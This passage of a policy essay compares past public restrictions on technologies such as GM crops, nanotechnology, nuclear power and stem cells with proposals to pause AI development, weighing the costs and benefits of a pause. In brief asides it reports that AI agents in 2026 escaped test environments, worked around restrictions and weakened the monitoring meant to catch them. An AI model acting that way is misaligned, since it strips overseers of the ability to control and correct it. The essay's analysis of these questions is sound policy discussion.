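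Many scientists expected nanotechnology to provoke a repeat of the GM dispute. Physics World's *Nano threats and challenges* (2003) described their nightmare as the public, "egged on by various pressure groups", rejecting the whole field. In June 2003, the British government responded by asking the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate nanotechnology.

The Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004) called for public debate, urgent research on the health and environmental effects of nanoparticles, and rules to limit people's exposure to them. The two academies behind the report treated self-copying robots as too remote to regulate and saw no case for a moratorium. Even so, ETC Group's *UK Report* (2004) called the result "a good start". ETC Group noted that the academies had disagreed with the science minister, who had said a year earlier that existing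 regulations were adequate. The academies had also considered Prince Charles's questions about who would control the technology and who would benefit.

No general ban followed. European regulators later adopted narrower rules, and since 2013 companies have had to label nanomaterials in cosmetics sold in the EU. Most people had never been very frightened. In a survey for the two academies in early 2004, after a year of grey goo stories, only 29% of people in Britain said they had heard of nanotechnology.

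The Dutch scholar Arie Rip thought that nanotechnology experts had misjudged the public. In *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists*, he examined their belief that the impasse over GM crops would recur with nanotechnology unless they behaved differently. According to *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, he called the resulting worry "nanophobia-phobia", and his best example was insiders' fear that a film of *Prey* would cause a major backlash. Critics of AI scare coverage could be misjudging the public in the same way. But the experts' worry may also have helped to prevent a backlash by leading the government to order an inquiry early.

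### What the three cases had in common, and what differed

All three technologies had a doomsday story and hostile press coverage, so frightening coverage is not enough by itself to produce a lasting restriction. The table compares five things that might explain the different results.

| | Recombinant DNA, United States | GM crops, Europe | Nanotechnology, Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in authorities | Low after Vietnam and Watergate | Low after BSE | Some damage from BSE and GM food |
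| Products people could see | None at first | Everyday food, often unlabelled | A few, such as sunscreen, which people rarely noticed |
| Organised opponents | Activist scientists, environmentalists and some local politicians | Environmental and consumer groups, organic farmers, newspapers and Green parties | A few small groups |
| Available substitutes | Few for the research itself | Ordinary crops at a similar price | Older materials for many products |
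| Scientists proposed rules first | Yes | No | Partly, when the government asked them |
| Result | Local halt, then rules that the NIH relaxed | Halt of about five years, with lasting effects | No general ban; later rules for some products |

A product that people encountered every day, and could easily do without, seems to have mattered more than distrust. Americans in 1976 had plenty of distrust and still let the research continue, so it was not decisive. *Go Mobilize* notes that people were much more willing to accept genetic engineering in medicine, where it offered them clear benefits. This comparison is better evidence than the table, because the technology was similar and people judged it in the same period.

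The scientists' early proposals on recombinant DNA frightened people in 1974, but they also gave officials a detailed set of rules that could be loosened one experiment at a time as evidence came in. European governments had no similar set of graduated rules for GM crops in 1999 and mostly had to choose between approving a crop and refusing it.

Organised opposition may be as much a result of public anger as a cause of it. A broad coalition formed against GM crops partly because food concerns everybody. Nanotechnology also had opponents, including the ETC Group. According to Toumey, Greenpeace briefly considered asking for a moratorium but settled for industry restraint and government oversight. Campaigners had little to organise around because no nanotechnology product had angered the public.

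Three cases are too few to show which of these features matters most. Five yes-or-no features can combine in 32 ways, and three cases cover at most three of those combinations. The cases were also chosen for variety, not as a fair sample of a larger group that includes nuclear power and stem cells. A writer could warn against scare coverage by citing only GM crops, or defend it by citing only Cambridge.

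Toumey compares such choices to the myths of the Trobriand Islanders in the western Pacific. The anthropologist Bronislaw Malinowski found that they told stories about their ancestors less to record the past than to justify who now held the land. To show how easily people can use the history of technology the same way, Toumey lists pairs of contradictory general lessons, such as that the press embraces new technologies and that the press denounces them. Both are sometimes true. He proposes that people choose a past case openly, by naming the features it shares with the present one.

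### Where AI differs

Companies add AI to products whether or not customers ask for it, as they did with GM ingredients. But many people find AI useful, while few shoppers could say what modified soya did for them, so a ban on existing AI should be much less popular than a ban on GM crops. This usefulness does less to protect future systems, because a halt on training more powerful models takes away nothing that people already have, as *Go Mobilize* points out.

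No small group of companies can remove AI from sale the way supermarkets removed GM food, and AI is part of too many services to boycott easily. AI companies are richer than the seed companies were, and governments see AI as a source of national power. A commenter on *Efficacy of AI Activism*, a forum post about whether protests can stop a technology, thought these differences were so large that campaigners could easily learn the wrong lessons from GM crops and nuclear power.

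*Go Mobilize* argued in 2023 that a pause on AI was unlikely soon, mainly because supporters of a pause had no powerful political allies. It added that AI had not yet had a "trigger event", a shocking incident that turns public opinion, as BSE had been for food. Since then, supporters have gained some allies in the senators who propose bans or kill switches, and the rogue-agent incidents and Coxon's resignation in 2026 have come closer to a trigger event.

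Those senators still face a harder task than the five European governments did. In Europe a GM crop was illegal to sell until officials approved it, so delay worked as a ban. US companies may release AI models unless a law stops them, so they can continue while Congress delays. An approval rule such as the one in the MONITOR Act would make delay block releases, as it did in Europe. Regulators under public pressure could then hold up new models without any vote on a ban, turning a rule that legislators meant as a safety check into a de facto halt. A deadline for each decision, with published reasons for any refusal, would reduce that risk.

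A halt on AI might also be harder to end than the one on recombinant DNA. The NIH relaxed its rules after years of experiments in which nothing terrible happened. A similar record would not reassure people who fear superintelligence, because they expect the disaster to come from a system more capable than any that researchers have tested. They would want researchers to understand how to control such a system first, and no one can say when that will happen.

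The local fight over data centers is probably the closest parallel to Cambridge in 1976. In both, a town used its own powers over a large institution that many residents disliked. But most of the towns that voted in November 2026 put a single question on the ballot, whereas the Cambridge council first stopped the work for a few months and paid attention to what a nurse, a clerk and a physician concluded after hearing both sides.

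## Whether restrictions make outcomes worse

A restriction on AI research could make people safer even if legislators passed it out of fear. Critics of scare coverage therefore have to show that a restriction would do more harm than it prevented. AI researcher Nora Belrose made that case in detail in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), six months after the pause letter. She argued that governments were unlikely ever to agree on a worldwide pause that achieved its aims. She thought even a worldwide pause would be a mistake, because the institutions enforcing it might turn into a permanent tyranny.

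In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) of the research group AI Impacts had already argued for taking a slowdown seriously. She wrote that people who fear a machine that could annihilate humanity can try to build a safer one first or try to stop anyone from building the dangerous one, and that the second option was obvious enough to deserve at least some consideration.

### Work that moves to less careful developers

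Vinge and Kurzweil both expected a ban to shift the work to others. In Belrose's account of how this might happen, the researchers who care least about safety would take jobs with laboratories in countries without a pause, and remote work would let them do so without leaving home. Governments outside the pause would encourage investment in AI to get ahead while they could. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the 2023 debate in which Belrose took part, a badly enforced pause would mainly hold back the companies that care most about safety, because they are the most likely to obey it.

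Grace doubted that competition makes restraint impossible. Countries have barely pursued human cloning or the genetic modification of people, though either might have given them an advantage. She also pointed out that a country gains nothing by winning a race to build a machine that kills everyone. But that prospect only deters governments that believe in the danger, and Belrose thought campaigners were unlikely to persuade all of them. Russell and Tegmark had cited the ban on chemical weapons, but Belrose rejected the comparison because AGI would be far more useful to an army.

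Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, wants the United States to pause first and decide later whether to continue. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that a pause would show China that America was serious and allow time to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China was determined to race anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. This would limit displacement, but only if American officials could tell in time that the talks had failed.

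An invented example shows how much displacement would be too much. Suppose that unrestricted AI development carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. A restriction cuts the risk to 5% where developers obey it, but work that moves to less careful developers carries a 20% risk. If the overall risk is an average weighted by share of the work, and *d* is the share that moves, then:

overall risk = 5% × (1 − *d*) + 20% × *d* = 5% + 15% × *d*

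If none of the work moves, the risk is 5%. If a fifth moves, it is 8%, and if half moves, it is 12.5%. The restriction lowers the risk below the original 10% only if less than a third of the work moves.

The limit changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Share that can move before the restriction does harm |
|---|---|
| No change | 33% |
| Displaced work carries a 12% risk | 71% |
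| Displaced work carries a 40% risk | 14% |
| The restriction cuts the risk to only 9% | 9% |
| The restriction cuts the risk to 1% | 47% |

Whether a restriction helps or harms depends as much on how much safer it makes the developers who stay as on how many leave, though people who oppose restrictions often concentrate on those who would leave. A rule that drives away 40% of the work can still help if it makes the rest much safer, while a weak rule can do harm even if it drives away only a tenth.

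Only work that moves because of the restriction counts as displaced. Suppose careless developers abroad were already doing a fifth of the world's AI work, at a 20% risk. If no work moved, the restriction would lower the overall risk from 12% to 8%. A rule would therefore not necessarily backfire just because some countries ignored it.

The averaging is the most doubtful part of the example, because a single project might cause a catastrophe. If obedient developers together carry a 5% risk, one displaced project, however small, carries the full 20%, and the two risks are independent, then the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95 × 0.80, or 24%. Displacing even one project would then be enough for the restriction to increase the risk.

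Alternatively, the risk might depend on who builds superintelligence first. If displaced developers have a one in 20 chance of finishing first, the risk is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 20%, or 5.75%. But if all the careful developers stop work, the displaced ones will finish first and the risk is 20%, although the danger may come years later. On this assumption, a total ban is worse than a safety rule if the same few developers would ignore either one.

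A country's lead over its rivals limits how long it can safely pause alone. Dario Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

### Research in secret

Stanford's 2016 panel feared that alarm would drive AI research underground. Belrose imagined that illegal laboratories in countries with a pause would rent computers abroad to avoid detection.

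Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the danger of superintelligent AI to a wide readership, warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that a pause with an exemption for national security would push AI work from companies into the armed forces. The work would be legal, but the public would know less about it, and it might concentrate on weapons. Countries that had signed a treaty might also cheat through covert programmes.

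Secret work on the most powerful models would be difficult at present, because the data centers that train them use as much electricity as a city and are hard to hide. Belrose expected secret work to become easier as chips became cheaper and smaller, so a ban would be easiest to enforce in its first years.

AI companies already keep much of their research secret, and some restrictions would reduce that secrecy. The SAFE AI Act, for example, would have government evaluators work inside the companies. Concern about secrecy is a good argument against bans and military exemptions, but a poor one against rules that give outsiders access to the companies.

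### Safety research that needs advanced models

Belrose's main argument about safety was that researchers learn by watching a system misbehave, correcting it and checking the result. A pause in 2023 would have left them testing ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align pretty well. She treated the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 as an earlier "pause", because safety researchers then had nothing like a general intelligence to study. They worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran toy experiments, which she thought produced poor results.

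But the field was also tiny and short of money before 2020, so the lack of advanced models may not explain its poor results. A pause now would leave researchers with much more to study than they had then. In 2026 AI agents escaped from test environments, worked around restrictions and weakened the monitoring meant to catch them. Researchers could spend years learning why, though they could not be sure their solutions would work on a more capable model.

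Bostrom thinks a pause is most valuable after developers have built AGI and before they release it widely, because researchers could then study the system itself and use it to help with safety work. He expects very rapid progress on safety for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and diminishing returns after that. He advises developing AGI quickly and deploying it slowly, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If he is right, a ban on training would come too early to be much use, while a rule requiring approval before release would come at about the right time.

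The rates of progress Bostrom uses are assumptions, since nobody has had an AGI to study. A finished system could also be dangerous before anyone releases it, as the escapes of 2026 showed. A company that has just built an extremely valuable product also has a strong financial incentive to cut the pause short. Bostrom accepts that safety tests are of little use unless the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

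### A sudden jump when the pause ends

Most proposals for a pause would stop companies from training larger models but let chipmakers continue improving chips. Belrose estimated that if the computing power a dollar buys kept doubling every two and a half years, as it did for graphics chips between 2006 and 2021, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after 20. If the pause then ended all at once, developers could immediately use the accumulated improvement, which researchers call an overhang.

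Belrose thinks nearly all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from sudden leaps in capability, because people would have little time to notice and correct faults. She thinks a pause could cause the kind of leap its supporters fear.

The size of the overhang depends on the length of the pause. At the same rate, chips would improve by only about 15% during the six months proposed in the pause letter. AI companies also fund much of the progress in chips, so a long halt would probably slow it. Governments could lift a pause in stages, though Belrose doubted that they would follow a careful schedule. They could also restrict the supply of chips or data centers, so that less unused computing power would build up.

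Belrose assumed that progress would be gradual without a pause, which looks less certain now than in 2023. In July 2026, AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* warned of "a real risk that capability development rapidly accelerates" once AI automates AI research. If a sudden jump is likely anyway, the overhang is a weaker reason to avoid a pause. But one signatory wrote that pacing AI would work only internationally, and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

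Some newer proposals are designed to avoid an overhang. In the LessWrong post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that companies test each new model for a fixed period before using it in their own research. The companies could keep training during the wait, partly so that algorithmic improvements would not pile up.

### Cures that come late

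If advanced AI could save lives, delaying it would lead to more deaths. Amodei has written about this from experience, since his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he still concludes that companies must slow down.

Bostrom reaches a less cautious conclusion. He notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live, and a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years by ending ageing. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone instead, building it raises life expectancy when:

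(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

Those figures compare building superintelligence immediately with never building it, but most people who want a pause want to build it later. Bostrom therefore uses other models to calculate how long to wait while safety improves. In the basic version, waiting another year makes sense if the fall in risk saves more people than would die during the year. If the risk falls by a tenth of its value each year, his formula gives a wait of about nine years when the risk starts at 50% and no wait when it starts at 10%.

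Bostrom's result for a 10% risk depends on a simplified death rate. He assumes that 2.5 people in 100 die each year, a constant rate that gives an average of 40 more years of life. But 170,000 deaths a day is 62 million a year, or fewer than 0.8 in 100 of the people now alive. Most people will die decades from now, so about a third as many would die during a short delay as his model implies. Waiting the first year would cut the risk from 10% to 9%, which saves one person in 100 on average. At the actual death rate, that is more people than would die during the year.

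A long delay is harder to justify in these terms. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project wants to put off superintelligence until 2040. Suppose it would otherwise arrive in 2028 and prevent all deaths from then on, which is extremely generous. The 12-year delay would then lead to about 740 million deaths, or 9% of the people now alive, so it would have to lower the risk of extinction by at least nine percentage points to save more of them than it lost. It would have to remove nearly all of a 10% risk, but removing a fifth of a 50% risk would be enough.

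Bostrom deliberately counts only existing people in these calculations. He notes that if future generations count too, even very long delays can be right when they make extinction less likely. He also says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was not reassured. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in the present circumstances and, at 58, thinks AI may keep him from reaching 65.

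A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* objected that people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives, and also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. But Bostrom's argument does show that a halt would have victims, many of them old, sick or poor people with little time to wait.

### A pause that becomes permanent

Bostrom worries that governments might extend a short pause again and again until it became a ban. He compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but always decides to wait a little longer. Officials might also delay each time the pause was due to end, because the danger would be immediate and the benefits further off. If the people in charge were always healthy and not very old, they would also have little personal reason to hurry.

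Belrose feared that a pause might end too early. As other countries caught up, voters and companies would press their government to lift the pause quickly, whatever the state of safety research. This is more likely if only one country pauses, because its rivals can catch up. A worldwide pause is more likely to last too long, because no competitor would be left to show people what they were missing. Bostrom would instead prefer the leading company to slow down by itself and use its lead for extra safety work. That pause would end when a competitor caught up, which might take only a few months.

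An expiry date in the law would keep a pause from continuing through neglect, but a frightened majority could still renew it every time. People who expect extinction would accept that risk, because a later government can reverse a ban but not an extinction. However, a repeal would not help people who had already died waiting for a cure.

### Six weeks at Anthropic

A short pause may delay AI very little. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it better from theft. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

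The AI Futures Project estimated that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thought the true figure was slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic stopped only one stage of the work, and its researchers could keep developing better methods.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Lifland expected this wait to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if it continued throughout the period of rapid progress. Amodei had proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, which would delay full automation by about two months.

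Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

These estimates all come from one model of events that have not happened, built by people who want a much longer halt. They are still useful for judging the critics' argument. If a six-week delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a few days, it probably puts off the benefits by about as little and gives rivals little chance to catch up. The delay could still be worthwhile, because Anthropic would have six more weeks to secure its model before training it. Only a much stronger restriction would cause the serious harms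 that Belrose and Bostrom describe.

### Nuclear power in Germany and Japan

Economists have measured what happened after some real restrictions, although none was meant to prevent anything as bad as extinction. Germany's nuclear phase-out is the clearest case of fear leading to a harmful restriction. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, about 250,000 Germans took part in protests. The government closed eight of the country's 17 reactors that year and two more by 2017.

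Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly data from 2010 to 2017 to estimate how much electricity each power plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. Their working paper put the cost at $12 billion a year and deaths from the extra air pollution at about 1,100 a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*. The estimate in the published version was €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. The effects lasted until at least 2019, even allowing for faster investment in renewable energy, according to emLab's *Out of phase*.

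The costs of Germany's nuclear closures are much easier to measure than the benefit of avoiding an accident. If the closures removed a one in 1,000 chance of a disaster each year, that disaster would have to cost €3 trillion to €8 trillion for Germany to break even, many times what Japan expects to spend on Fukushima. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the danger to think the closures worthwhile. Yet 81% of Germans supported the policy in a 2015 survey.

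Germany's experience shows that frightened voters can overlook ordinary deaths that a restriction causes, but restricting AI could still do more good than harm. A catastrophe that killed everyone would be so much worse than a reactor accident that even a small reduction in the risk could outweigh a large harm. The harm in Germany also came from the coal that replaced nuclear power. The closest equivalent in AI is work by less careful developers, and nobody knows how much of that a restriction would cause.

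Japan stopped all its reactors after the Fukushima accident and burned more fossil fuel instead. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, compared regions where electricity prices rose by different amounts. Where prices rose more, people used less energy and more of them died in very cold weather. The 2019 working paper version of the study estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities that held 28% of Japan's population.

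In a brief on that earlier version, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, the three economists compared this with the accident. The evacuation had caused an estimated 1,232 deaths, and radiation was projected to eventually cause another 130. They concluded that stopping the reactors had contributed to more deaths than the accident. The abstract of the 2021 version omits that comparison. Most of the deaths attributed to the accident also resulted from a precaution, the evacuation.

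A limit on AI could do similar hidden harm, for example by making a medical service more expensive. But people need heating to survive a cold night, and few depend on AI in that way yet. The Japanese study is a better guide to what might happen if a government switched off AI services that hospitals already used than to the effects of a halt on training new models.

### Stem cells and ChatGPT

American limits on stem cell research are closer to a restriction on science. In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for work on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) used scientific publications and citations to estimate that American research in the field fell 35% to 40% short of the level expected without the policy. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. Scientists at elite American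 universities and those who worked with foreign partners led the later recovery.

The result suggests that researchers find ways around a restriction, most easily when they have money and connections. The shortfall exceeds the one-third limit in the invented example, but it measures American work that did not happen, not work that moved abroad. The policy also left privately funded research legal. Companies pay for most advanced AI research, so a similar limit on government grants would hardly affect them, while a ban on private work might have a much larger effect than the stem cell policy did.

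Italy's month-long block on ChatGPT in 2023 is the only one of these cases that involved AI. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional GitHub users in Italy and other European countries. The Italian programmers' output fell by about half relative to the others' in the first two working days after the ban, then recovered. Italians' use of tools for bypassing internet restrictions also increased.

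The two economists found more mixed effects in a later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered more than 36,000 GitHub users. Less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The short-term harm from the ban was therefore smaller and less certain than the first study suggested.

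Italians could get round the block in minutes because ChatGPT was still running in other countries. This is good evidence that one country will struggle to keep its citizens away from an existing AI service, but we can't infer much from it about a limit on training. To evade such a limit, a company would need thousands of advanced chips, a building to put them in and enough electricity to run them.
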